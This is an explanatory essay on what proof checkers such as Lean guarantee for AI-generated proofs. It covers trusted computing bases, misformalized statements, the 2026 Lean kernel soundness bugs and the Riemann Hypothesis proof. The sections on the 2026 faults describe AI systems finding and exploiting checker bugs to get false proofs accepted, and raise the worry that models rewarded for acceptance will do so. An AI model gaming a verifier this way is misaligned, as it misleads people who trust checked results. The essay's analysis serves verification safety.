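# What formal verification guarantees about AI-generated results

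## What a proof checker guarantees

Formal verification means using a computer to check, by strict rules of logic, that a theorem holds or that a program meets stated requirements. Someone first writes a specification, which states in a formal language what the result must satisfy. For a theorem, the specification is the statement to be proved. A person or a machine then writes a formal proof, which spells out every step so fully that a program called a proof checker can check it and accept or reject it. Mathematicians and programmers usually do this work in a proof assistant, which is software for writing formal statements and proofs, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle.

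For decades, the pace of formal proof depended on human labour. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, by the mathematician Thomas Hales (2026), reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, consisting of 13 million lines of Lean that its systems had generated in 11 days. Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, so anyone who believes the theorem because of this proof is relying on the program that accepted it.

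The computer scientist Robert Pollack asked about this same situation, with the same theorem, almost thirty years earlier in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1997). He separated the question of whether a supposed proof is a derivation in the formal system from the question of whether it proves the theorem its author claims. A proof checker can settle only the first, because it cannot check the formal statement against what the author meant.

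### Why checking is easier than finding

Each step of a formal proof applies a rule. A typical rule lets one conclude B from "A implies B" together with A. To check one use of it, a program compares three formulas and confirms that they fit the pattern. Finding a proof involves choosing among many rules and earlier lines at every point, and may require a lemma that nobody has thought of. Gödel and Turing showed that no program of fixed size can prove every theorem, so programmers keep adding features to their provers. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) describes the resulting programs as "large and ugly". A checker can stay small because it does not need these features.

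The claim that proofs are harder to find than to check is strictly a belief, and George Necula describes it as one in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). If P equalled NP, which nobody has ruled out, there would be a fast general method for finding proofs of a given length in ordinary logical systems. In practice, the gap between finding and checking is wide. The small checker that Appel and colleagues built checked a proof of 287,285 lines in under ten seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

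Checking a proof still takes computing resources. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, says he ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines. Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. A short proof is not always quick to check, either. The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* prove 2 + 2 = 4 in only a few symbols by leaving the arithmetic to the checker.

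A proof checker removes the need to trust a proof's author. In *Lean*, lecture notes from an MIT cryptography course, Freer and Subramanian (2026) compare a formal proof to a cryptographic certificate, which one party produces by any means and another verifies with a simple procedure. A language model that is wrong nine times in ten can therefore be the author, provided that the checker rejects the wrong proofs. But readers must still trust the checker, and using another tool to check it raises the same problem for that tool. In *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry*, Barendregt (2007) argues that this regress stops only if the last tool in the chain is simple enough.

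### Three ways to keep the checker small

The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn conceived the Automath system in 1968. Geuvers and Nederpelt (2022), in *Characteristics of de Bruijn's early proof checker Automath*, call it the first theorem prover that actually worked. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, describes a design rule named after de Bruijn. A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it stores the complete low-level proof, so that a small, separately written program can check it later. A sceptic can write that program and then needs to trust only it and the logic. Rocq and Lean both work this way.

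In 1972 Robin Milner's proof assistant at Stanford, LCF, ran on a machine that could address little more than one megabyte, and stored proofs soon filled its memory. Milner had the next version store only the theorems and discard their proofs. To stop users from declaring a theorem without proving it, he made "theorem" a protected data type in the programming language. The only starting values of that type are the axioms, and the only operations that produce new values are the rules of inference. For example, one operation takes the theorem "A implies B" and the theorem A and returns the theorem B. The programming language prevents any proof-searching code a user adds, however bad, from producing a theorem in any other way.

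The protected part is the kernel, the small core of code that acceptance of a proof depends on. HOL Light, a proof assistant in this family, has a kernel of fewer than 500 lines, according to Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof*, and people can check it by hand. The drawback, as Paulson notes, is that the LCF design produces no certificate for others to inspect, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that checked the proof.

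Necula carried the idea from mathematics to software. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes the original setting, in which an operating system has to run code from an untrusted supplier, such as a filter that selects which network packets to pass to an application. The operating system publishes a safety policy that states which operations are allowed and under what conditions. The supplier compiles the program and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system then runs a fixed procedure over the machine code to compute a logical formula whose truth implies that the code is safe, and checks that the attached proof proves that formula. If it does, the code runs at full speed with no further checks.

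If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the altered code still satisfies the receiver's safety policy. The receiver in Necula's scheme therefore doesn't need a signature or any trust in the supplier, which makes the method appealing for AI-written code too. But proof-carrying code also relies on the receiver to write the policy. When a single AI system supplies the program, the specification and the proof, the untrusted supplier has taken over the receiver's job of deciding what must be proved.

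Appel and colleagues set out to build the smallest useful checker for proof-carrying code on Sparc processors, and got it down to 803 lines of C. They warned that "an accurate checker does no good if it checks the wrong theorem," and their specification of what "safe" meant took another 1,865 lines, more than half of them describing what the processor's instructions do.

### One theorem from statement to verdict

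Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, and it is now the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. Its human-reviewed library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions by Hales's count. A small example from Freer and Subramanian, with the variables renamed, shows the whole process. It concerns the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each bit of a message with a bit of a secret key.

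```
def bxor : Bool → Bool → Bool
  | true,  true  => false
  | false, false => false
  | _,     _     => true

def enc (msg key : Bool) : Bool := bxor msg key

theorem otp_roundtrip (msg key : Bool) : enc (enc msg key) key = msg := by
  cases msg <;> cases key <;> rfl
```

The statement is the part between the theorem's name and `:=`. It means that for every message bit `msg` and key bit `key`, encrypting `msg` twice with `key` gives `msg` back. The definitions of `enc` and `bxor` are also part of the specification, because the statement means nothing without them.

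The commands after `by` are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. The two uses of `cases` split the problem into the four combinations of true and false, and `rfl` proves each case by computing both sides. When both bits are true, the inner encryption gives false, and the outer one combines false with true to give true, which equals `msg`.

The tactics are programs that produce the proof, which is a term in Lean's logic. In that logic every proposition is a type, and a proof of the proposition is a term of that type, so checking a proof is the kind of type checking that compilers do. Lean's kernel checks whether the finished term has the type `enc (enc msg key) key = msg`, regardless of whether a student or a language model typed the last line. A buggy tactic can fail to build a valid term, but it cannot make the kernel accept an invalid one.

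A proof that the kernel accepts may still rest on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms otp_roundtrip` lists every axiom on which the theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. Here it lists only `propext`, the axiom that logically equivalent propositions are equal. This is one of Lean's three standard axioms. The others are `Quot.sound`, which makes equivalent elements equal in a quotient, and `Classical.choice`, which supplies an element of any nonempty type.

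Any other name on the list needs an explanation. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's official manual, shows that an author can declare a false axiom and derive 2 = 5 from it, and Lean will accept the proof. Programmers write `sorry` where a proof is still missing, and it appears on the list as `sorryAx`, even if the theorem depends on the missing proof only through a long chain of lemmas. But the code that prints the list is outside the kernel, and Rute (2025) warned Lean users that this code could contain bugs.

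### What has to work

Appel and colleagues define the trusted computing base, or trusted base, as all the code that a user must trust to be correct. In a wider sense, it includes everything that must work for an accepted result to be right.

| Layer | For a theorem | For a running program |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and axioms | Must be free of contradiction | The same |
| Kernel | Must apply the rules correctly | The same |
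| Parser and exporter | Must pass on the statement that people read | The same |
| Compiler and runtime | Those that built and ran the checker | Also those that translate and run the program |
| Operating system | During the check | Also whenever the program runs |
| Hardware | During the check | Also whenever the program runs |

The logic is probably the least worrying layer. A contradiction in it would make every statement provable, but Hales points to a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates a close relative of Lean's type theory into standard set theory with some additional axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that type theory would therefore imply a contradiction in the extended set theory.

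Lean's kernel has about 8,000 lines of C++, which is small compared with the rest of the system but much larger than HOL Light's kernel. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. A bug in the kernel can break soundness, as one did in 2026.

The kernel checks terms that a parser produces from the text a person reads, and Lean gives authors great freedom over notation. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that someone could redefine the natural numbers, or the operations on them, and then prove something that merely looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. An exporter, which writes the finished proof to a file for a second checker, could also garble a statement. Such parts can't simply be left out. Appel and colleagues used 428 of their checker's 803 lines for a parser, because without it a person would have had to inspect a graph of 22,270 nodes to know what the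 checker was checking.

A proof checker's guarantee can depend on two compilers. The first translates the checker itself into machine code. If it does so wrongly, or if its author hid a back door in it, the checker may accept invalid proofs. Appel and colleagues considered this risk and noted that their compiled checker came to 3,900 instructions, which a patient person could read. Lean is far too big for that. The second compiler matters only for proofs about programs. When a programmer proves something about a function written in Lean, the kernel checks the function's definition, but the machine runs the compiled version. The compiler discards the proofs, and the kernel does not check that the translation is correct.

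Lean users can choose to rely on computation that the kernel doesn't check. The `native_decide` tactic runs compiled code and accepts the answer, which is up to 10,000 times faster than the kernel's own evaluation, according to Freer and Subramanian. The theorem then also depends on the compiler being correct. Current versions of Lean add a separate axiom for each such computation, so the axiom report shows that the tactic was used.

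The operating system and the hardware must still be trusted, and Pollack concedes that machine-checked mathematics therefore depends on empirical knowledge about the physical world, which informal mathematics does not need. For a theorem, running an independent checker on a different computer reduces the risk a good deal, because the same accidental fault is unlikely to occur twice. Rechecking the proof does not protect a verified program while it runs, because a processor error can still corrupt the output.

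How carefully a proof needs to be checked depends on who wrote it. The official Lean manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to deceive or to exploit bugs, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Tactics are programs, and while Lean builds a proof they can do anything on the user's machine, including damage the files the check depends on. For the riskiest cases, the manual recommends that the user write the theorem's statement in a separate trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sealed environment, checks the result outside it, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file. This restores Necula's division of labour. The manual lists several remaining assumptions, including that the logic is sound, the sandbox is secure, no bug is common to all the checkers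 in use, and the trusted file contains no human error.

### Verifiers that contain the search

A verifier is any tool that checks a program or proof against a specification. Many of the verifiers that programmers use, including Dafny and Verus, have no small kernel. The programmer specifies what must hold before and after each function runs. The tool translates the program and these conditions into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, usually Microsoft's Z3, which decides such formulas automatically. The solver searches for a case that violates the conditions, and if it reports that none exists, the tool accepts the program.

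Necula's receiver also computed a formula from the code, but then required a proof of it. Dafny and Verus ordinarily accept the solver's answer without a proof. The trusted base therefore includes the translation into formulas and the whole solver, including its search strategies. Z3 has hundreds of thousands of lines of code. A mistake in the search can invalidate Dafny's guarantee, whereas in Lean it only leaves the user without a proof. In return, Dafny and Verus automate more of the work, because the solver fills in many steps that a Lean user would have to supply by tactic or by hand. Some solvers can write out proofs for a separate checker, so the larger trusted base is partly a matter of convenience.

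### If the base works, the result meets the specification

A proof checker guarantees that, if everything in the trusted base works, an accepted result meets its specification. For a theorem, this means that the formal statement, read with its definitions, follows from the reported axioms. For a program, it means that the program behaves as specified, provided the compiler and the machine work correctly.

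Suppose someone wants a sorting program and writes the specification "the output is in order", meaning that for every input list, no element of the output is greater than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. A perfect checker will rightly accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times. That requirement rules out the empty-list program, but a program that tries every possible arrangement until it finds a sorted one still passes, even though it might not finish sorting fifty numbers in anyone's lifetime.

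The one-time-pad theorem, which states that applying `enc` twice returns the original message, has a similar gap. It would also hold if `enc` returned the message unchanged, so although the theorem is true and useful, it establishes nothing about secrecy.

Mathematics offers some protection here, because the statements are often old and well understood, but the translation into formal language can go wrong. Up to the choice of letters, this is Buzzard's plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no two positive whole numbers raised to the same power, three or higher, add up to a third number raised to that power:

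```
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The statement compiles in Lean because it is well-formed, but it is false. Lean's natural numbers ℕ include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring *x*, *y* and *z* to be positive fixes the problem. Such an error is called a misformalization, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal one it is supposed to express. This one is fairly harmless, because a false statement has no proof and any attempt to prove it will fail. An automated prover might even return a valid proof of the negation, which would alarm people until someone read the definition.

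Misformalizations that are true do more damage, because the proof checker accepts their proofs. Freer and Subramanian point to a lemma in Mathlib that gives the derivative of *x*^*p* as *p*·*x*^(*p*−1) with no conditions. The lemma holds even for the square root at 0, where no derivative exists, because Mathlib's derivative function returns 0 wherever a function has no derivative and its power function makes the right-hand side 0 as well. The lemma is correct as stated, but a reader could wrongly take it to mean that the derivative always exists.

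An expert can spot such problems in a two-line statement, but the statement of a recent result may depend on thousands of lines of definitions, which someone also has to read. When the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, the meaning of its statement depended on around 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the ones that define the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This argument has some merit, because a mistake in the definition of one sporadic group would most likely leave a gap in the list and make the theorem false. But a definition loose enough to admit groups that don't belong on the list would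 make the theorem easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

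## Two faults found in Lean in 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with the help of an AI system. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Mathematicians have tried for decades to prove this. Kumar's disproof contained no `sorry`, the kernel accepted it, and the axiom report was empty.

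Three days later Kiran Gopinathan found that the disproof exploited a bug in the kernel. He reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a proposition that should have no proof, and reported the bug as issue 14576. On 1 August Leonardo de Moura published an account of what had gone wrong, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

### The argument that the kernel skipped

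Lean users define most types inductively, by listing the ways to build their values. A natural number, for example, is either zero or the successor of another natural number. The kernel checks each such declaration and derives from it a rule for proofs by induction. This gets harder when a type is nested, meaning that its values contain some other structure filled with values of the same type. A tree is a typical case:

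```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

Each tree is a node that holds a list of smaller trees. To process the declaration, the kernel replaces `List Tree` with an auxiliary type, a copy of the list type made specially for trees, and checks the result. This loses nothing for lists, because the element type also appears in the copy. But a type can also have a phantom parameter, which none of its values store. The copy omitted whatever the author supplied for that parameter, so the kernel never checked it.

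The kernel is supposed to check that every term in a declaration is well-typed, but it failed to check one. An attacker could use this gap to pass off a value of one type as a value of another and derive False, from which any statement follows. In the security advisory *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the bug to prove 0 = 1 with Lean's strictest checking turned on and no axioms listed in the report.

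A mathematician typing a proof would not have hit this bug by accident, because the part of Lean that processes ordinary text does its own check of the argument and catches the ill-typed term. To get around that check, someone has to write a metaprogram (a program that runs inside Lean while it builds a proof) that sends the declaration straight to the kernel.

The check had probably been missing for more than four and a half years. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every Lean 4 release before 4.32.2 as affected. In December 2021, Mario Carneiro, who wrote his thesis on Lean's type theory, was already describing nested inductive types as the biggest new thing in the Lean 4 kernel.

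Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, and Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2, which contains the fix, are dated the same day. Brossard wrote in an advisory on 2 August that no stable release had the fix yet, but de Moura had already announced the patch releases. Kumar's disproof is the only published result linked to the bug in any of these accounts.

### One proof, two unrelated bugs

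Kumar's disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. This was the most worrying part of the episode, because a second checker is supposed to catch the mistakes of the first.

Unlike the official kernel, nanoda checked the phantom argument, but it had a different bug in how it handled expressions that extract a field from a structure. The disproof put an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted in the position that the kernel never checked. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and a fix had come out a week before anyone reported the kernel's bug, so an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the disproof.

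Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for cross-checking, that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This is a good argument for accidental mistakes, because a proof containing one gets past two checkers only if both miss it. But someone who wants a false proof accepted can look for a bug in each checker and write a proof that triggers both, even if the bugs are unrelated.

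Brossard concluded that independent rechecking had not been enough to stop this flaw. De Moura concluded that rechecking still works as long as people keep both programs up to date, since getting a false proof past both took two distinct bugs. A second checker therefore makes a false proof harder to construct but doesn't rule one out.

The second checker's independence also matters. Lean4lean, a version of the kernel written in Lean itself, had bug 14576 too, because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code. Lean's page on lean4lean describes it as "not really an independent implementation". Lean's developers run a public site where anyone can submit a kernel, and its page *Test "nested-unused-param"* records how 19 programs now respond to a proof that exploits the bug. Fifteen reject it. The only two that accept it are an old official kernel and a program that parses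 proofs without checking them. But the fifteen include lean4lean and two builds of the official kernel, so their rejections are not all independent.

Comparator, the tool Lean's manual recommends for proofs from untrusted authors, gave no protection by itself. It keeps the author's metaprograms away from the final check, but the malformed declaration was part of the exported proof, which Comparator passed to the same faulty kernel. The Lean project now urges anyone who must deal with malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda as well.

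### A short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The security company Trail of Bits published the other fault on 9 September, five days after Anthropic announced its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean 4.33.1 apparently accepting a proof of the same theorem only a few lines long. Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review.

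The fault was in a low-level function that extracts a slice of a string. When the slice is one byte long and starts extremely far past the end of the string, Lean's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled version returned the entire original string.

Trail of Bits turned this disagreement into a proof by using native evaluation, a shortcut provided by the `native_decide` tactic. Running a program that returns true or false can settle many statements, such as the claim that a particular number is prime. With the ordinary `decide` tactic, the kernel evaluates the program itself by following the logical definitions, whereas with `native_decide` it accepts the compiled program's answer as an axiom, without checking it.

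The trusted base then includes the compiler and any native code that replaces a library function. In the Trail of Bits example, ordinary evaluation proved that the slice was empty, and native evaluation proved that the same slice contained the words "a truly marvelous proof". Together, these results imply that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from that contradiction.

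The kernel worked correctly in this case, but it was given a false axiom. The theorem's axiom report lists the three standard axioms and a fourth with `native_decide` in its name, so anyone who ran the report could see that the proof depended on compiled code. By contrast, the report for Brossard's proof of 0 = 1 showed nothing unusual.

A fourth axiom is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that a theorem is false, because people also use native evaluation for legitimate calculations. If the calculations behind such axioms are small enough, a reader can rerun them with a slower method.

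The axiom report offers less protection to people who verify programs. Suppose a programmer had proved by ordinary means that a slicing function never returns more text than the caller asked for. That proof would have used only the function's logical definition, and its axiom report would have shown nothing unusual, but the compiled function could still have returned the whole string.

Lean's developers first dealt with the memory-safety problem, which let compiled code read memory it should not have been able to access. A developer opened a fix about 90 minutes after the company's report, and it was merged about three hours after the report. The disagreement between the two versions of the function took five days to resolve. All stable releases up to 4.33.1 have the fault, and the release candidate 4.34.0-rc1 has the full repair.

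### How often proof assistants have been wrong

These were two of many faults that people found in Lean that summer. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, dated 10 August, list five soundness bugs, including 14576, and one possible soundness bug. Two of the five could get a false proof past comparator if the user ran no other checker. Lean's notes (2026) for version 4.33.1, dated 21 August, add two more soundness bugs. Lean's notes (2026) date the first of these fixes to 22 July, so Lean's developers fixed at least seven soundness bugs in thirty days.

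AI systems had a part in finding or exploiting several of them. The table sets four of the seven beside the string-slicing fault.

| Fault | Release with the fix | Part played by AI | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel allowed stray variables in some definitions | 4.32.1 | Patrick Hulin found it with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator unaffected |
| Kernel skipped a phantom argument (14576) | 4.32.2 | Helped Kumar produce his disproof | Current nanoda rejects the proof |
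| Kernel's test for equality depended on earlier tests | 4.33.1 | OpenAI's internal models found it, and an agent built two exploits | Nanoda rejects both |
| Kernel misjudged whether a term was a proposition | 4.33.1 | OpenAI's internal models generated an exploit | Nanoda accepted a false proof |
| Compiled string slicing disagreed with its definition | 4.34.0-rc1 | Trail of Bits found it while using GPT-5.6 | Axiom report shows the extra axiom |

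The equality bug shows how subtle these faults can be. The kernel tests whether two expressions are equal by computation, but the test sometimes fails to recognise expressions that are equal. It might confirm that *a* equals *b* and that *b* equals *c*, but miss that *a* equals *c*. To save time, the kernel stored expressions it had found equal in groups, so after confirming the first two equalities it would also accept the third. That answer was correct, but it meant the result of a test could depend on which tests had been run before. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to make the kernel generate an induction rule that did not fit its own type, and derived False from that rule.

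Nanoda, which Bailey wrote separately, accepted a false proof based on the fault in judging propositions. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean, the port of the official code, does not have this bug. The other fault, 14576, affected lean4lean but not nanoda. The checkers therefore have no simple ranking, and someone who can run only one extra checker cannot know in advance which will help.

Other faults were in software the kernel runs on. The same August release repaired an overflow in Lean's runtime that could corrupt the kernel's memory. It also moved the official builds to a newer version of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic on very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could produce wrong results in rare cases. These faults do not affect kernels that use neither Lean's runtime nor GMP.

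Older proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. Rocq's developers keep a public list of theirs, and Sozeau and colleagues, in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), reported an average of one critical bug a year. They attributed the bugs to the implementation and considered the underlying theory very stable. Isabelle's best-known problem was in how it checked definitions. It looked for circular definitions among constants but did not trace dependencies through types. Kunčar and Popescu, in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (2015), showed that a user could therefore define a constant using a type, define that type using the constant, and derive a contradiction.

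The difference between seven bugs in a month for Lean and one a year for Rocq doesn't mean that Lean is that much worse. Lean's count covers a month in which its developers were auditing their kernel in response to the first reports, while outsiders searched it with strong AI models. Rocq's average comes from years when nobody had such models. Most of the Lean bugs probably existed long before July, as 14576 did, and a similar search of Rocq or Isabelle might well find more bugs than their past records suggest.

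Lean's developers also changed the kernel to limit the harm from some future mistakes. Previously, when the kernel generated an induction rule for a new type, it installed the rule without checking it again. Now it checks the rule's type and confirms that computing with the rule gives a result of the right type. These checks can catch a bad rule even if nobody has found the bug that produced it.

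### From buggy kernels to doubtful proofs

Hales begins with the logic when he asks whether Lean is reliable. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which leads to a contradiction because this set is a member of itself exactly when it is not. Lean's logic descends from type theory, which avoids the paradox by making such a set a syntax error. Hales adds that set theory can also be translated into type theory, the reverse of Werner's translation.

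Neither fault gives any reason to doubt this argument. De Moura described 14576 as "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". But the argument gives only limited assurance about the kernel people run, because a proof that the logic is consistent does not show that several thousand lines of C++ implement it correctly. Carneiro also described his thesis as somewhat out of date because Lean 4 had changed the kernel in ways that affected the theory, above all by adding nested inductive types. Bug 14576 was in the code for those types.

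On the Xena blog, Buzzard considers a much more sceptical view, which he thinks is too simple. It holds that Lean has had a soundness bug and may have others, and that AI systems will exploit whatever gets their work accepted, so we can't conclude much from Lean's verdict. I agree with him on at least the first half of the argument.

A soundness bug means that the kernel will accept at least one invalid proof. To doubt a particular theorem because of the bug, a reader needs some reason to think that its proof is one of those invalid proofs.

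The two faults give little reason to doubt proofs that people write honestly. Nobody triggers 14576 by accident while writing ordinary Lean, and the string-slicing fault leaves a trace in the axiom report. Anyone with an older proof can also run it through the corrected kernel, as Brossard advises organisations with security-critical proofs to do. If the proof passes, that particular bug is no longer a reason to doubt it.

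People have also rechecked important AI-generated results with other checkers. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, runs to hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean. De Moura told Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that members of the Lean community had run it through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. A mistake could still have gone undetected, but only if every one of those checkers had a bug that let it through, whether the same bug or different ones.

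The sceptic's point about AI systems is harder to answer. "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels," de Moura commented after the Collatz episode, and he expected more cases. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes plans at the big AI companies to rewrite important software so that it is secure by construction, and predicts that they will train models to prove theorems in Lean. A model rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof gets the same reward for exploiting a bug. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone, and it can make far more attempts than a human author would.

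Both false proofs in this section were also easy to suspect. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture was bound to attract experts, and nobody would believe a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But a false proof that a file-reading program never overruns its memory would look much like thousands of genuine proofs, and it might be years before anyone had a reason to examine it. For results like that, running several up-to-date checkers written by different people is a better safeguard than waiting for a claim to look strange.

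## The Riemann Hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website announcing a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. He released the proof without a paper, as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. A day later, in the Lean community blog post *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct, though none of their members could have read it by then.

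The closest precedent was Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. Buzzard had a five-year project to formalise the same theorem, and de Moura told Superinteressante that Buzzard laughed in April when people asked whether AI would help. Anthropic's systems then formalised it in 11 days. But mathematicians had accepted the theorem since the 1990s, when Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, completed a proof that other experts read. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* claims novelty only for the verification. If Lean had accepted that proof by mistake, the theorem would still have been true. The Riemann Hypothesis had no earlier proof, so confidence in the result depended entirely on the checks.

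### What Alpöge and Claude proved

For a complex number *s*, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* and so on. The sum converges only when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, but there is exactly one differentiable way to extend the function to every other complex number except 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the extended function have real part 1/2, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros control how far the count of primes up to *x* can stray from its predicted value, and if the hypothesis is true, that error is at most roughly √*x*. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) states that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

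The release contains four other theorems. One is the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in arithmetic progressions, such as the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. Mathematicians often use the name Generalized Riemann Hypothesis for much broader families of functions, which Alpöge's theorems do not cover.

The argument builds on one that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution, just as (*x* − 2)⁵ has a zero repeated five times at 2. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats. So if the zero at each solution repeats *m* times, there are at most *d*/*m* solutions.

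Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart of a repeated zero, because testing for a repeated zero involves taking derivatives. In the parts of his note reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says a toy problem led him and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts instead, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the prime powers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, each providing part of the effect of a repeated zero.

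Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* quotes a footnote in which Alpöge warned that his account of Claude's parts "might make zero sense" and left it to the Lean code to settle any doubt. The Lean code was real, and it was the only thing anyone could check. Alpöge had also written that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. News reports repeated the figure until 23 November, when he said it had been a joke and apologised, as Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) recounts.

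### Reading Mathlib's definition

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard published four questions on the Xena blog for judging an AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly the formal statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. The joint statement of 21 November answers them in order.

The first answer depends on a definition in Mathlib. With one letter changed and arrows for "implies", it reads:

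```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ z : ℂ,
    riemannZeta z = 0 →
    (¬∃ n : ℕ, z = -2 * (n + 1)) →
    z ≠ 1 →
    z.re = 1 / 2
```

The statement applies to every complex number `z` that meets three conditions. The first, `riemannZeta z = 0`, limits it to zeros of the zeta function. The second excludes the well-known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which the hypothesis does not cover. Lean's natural numbers begin at 0, so `n + 1` makes the list start at −2.

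The condition `z ≠ 1` is there because a Lean function must return a value for every input, and the zeta function has no value at 1, where the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Mathlib's `riemannZeta` therefore returns a number at 1 that has no mathematical significance. If that number were 0, then 1 would count as a zero with real part 1, and without the condition the formal hypothesis would be false for a reason unrelated to primes. The number is in fact about −0.98, so the condition isn't strictly necessary, but it means readers don't have to check the value.

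The conclusion, `z.re = 1 / 2`, means that the real part of `z` is one half. Lean uses ordinary division here because `z.re` is a real number. If 1 and 2 were natural numbers, Lean would evaluate `1 / 2` to 0.

Every extra condition weakens a theorem, and a careless or dishonest author could add one that excludes the hard cases. These conditions exclude only points that Riemann's conjecture also excludes.

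A reader must still check that `riemannZeta` is the zeta function, but can do so without studying Mathlib's definition. Mathlib contains proofs that `riemannZeta` equals the usual infinite sum wherever the real part of the input exceeds 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties, apart from its value at 1. The definition is more complicated than the infinite sum because Mathlib assigns the value 0 to sums that don't converge. If `riemannZeta` were defined as the sum, every number with real part 1 or less would be a zero, and the hypothesis would be trivially false.

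Mathlib's contributors wrote the definition, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose its wording, and experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted it. Stating the theorem took a single line on top of Mathlib, while some recent theorems need thousands of lines of new definitions.

### Compiling 175,187 files

Buzzard asks whether the code compiles because Lean must run the tactics to produce a finished proof that a kernel can check. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the MIT mathematician Sutherland (2026), is the most detailed record of the early checks. His build finished without errors on the day of the announcement. The full build takes 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

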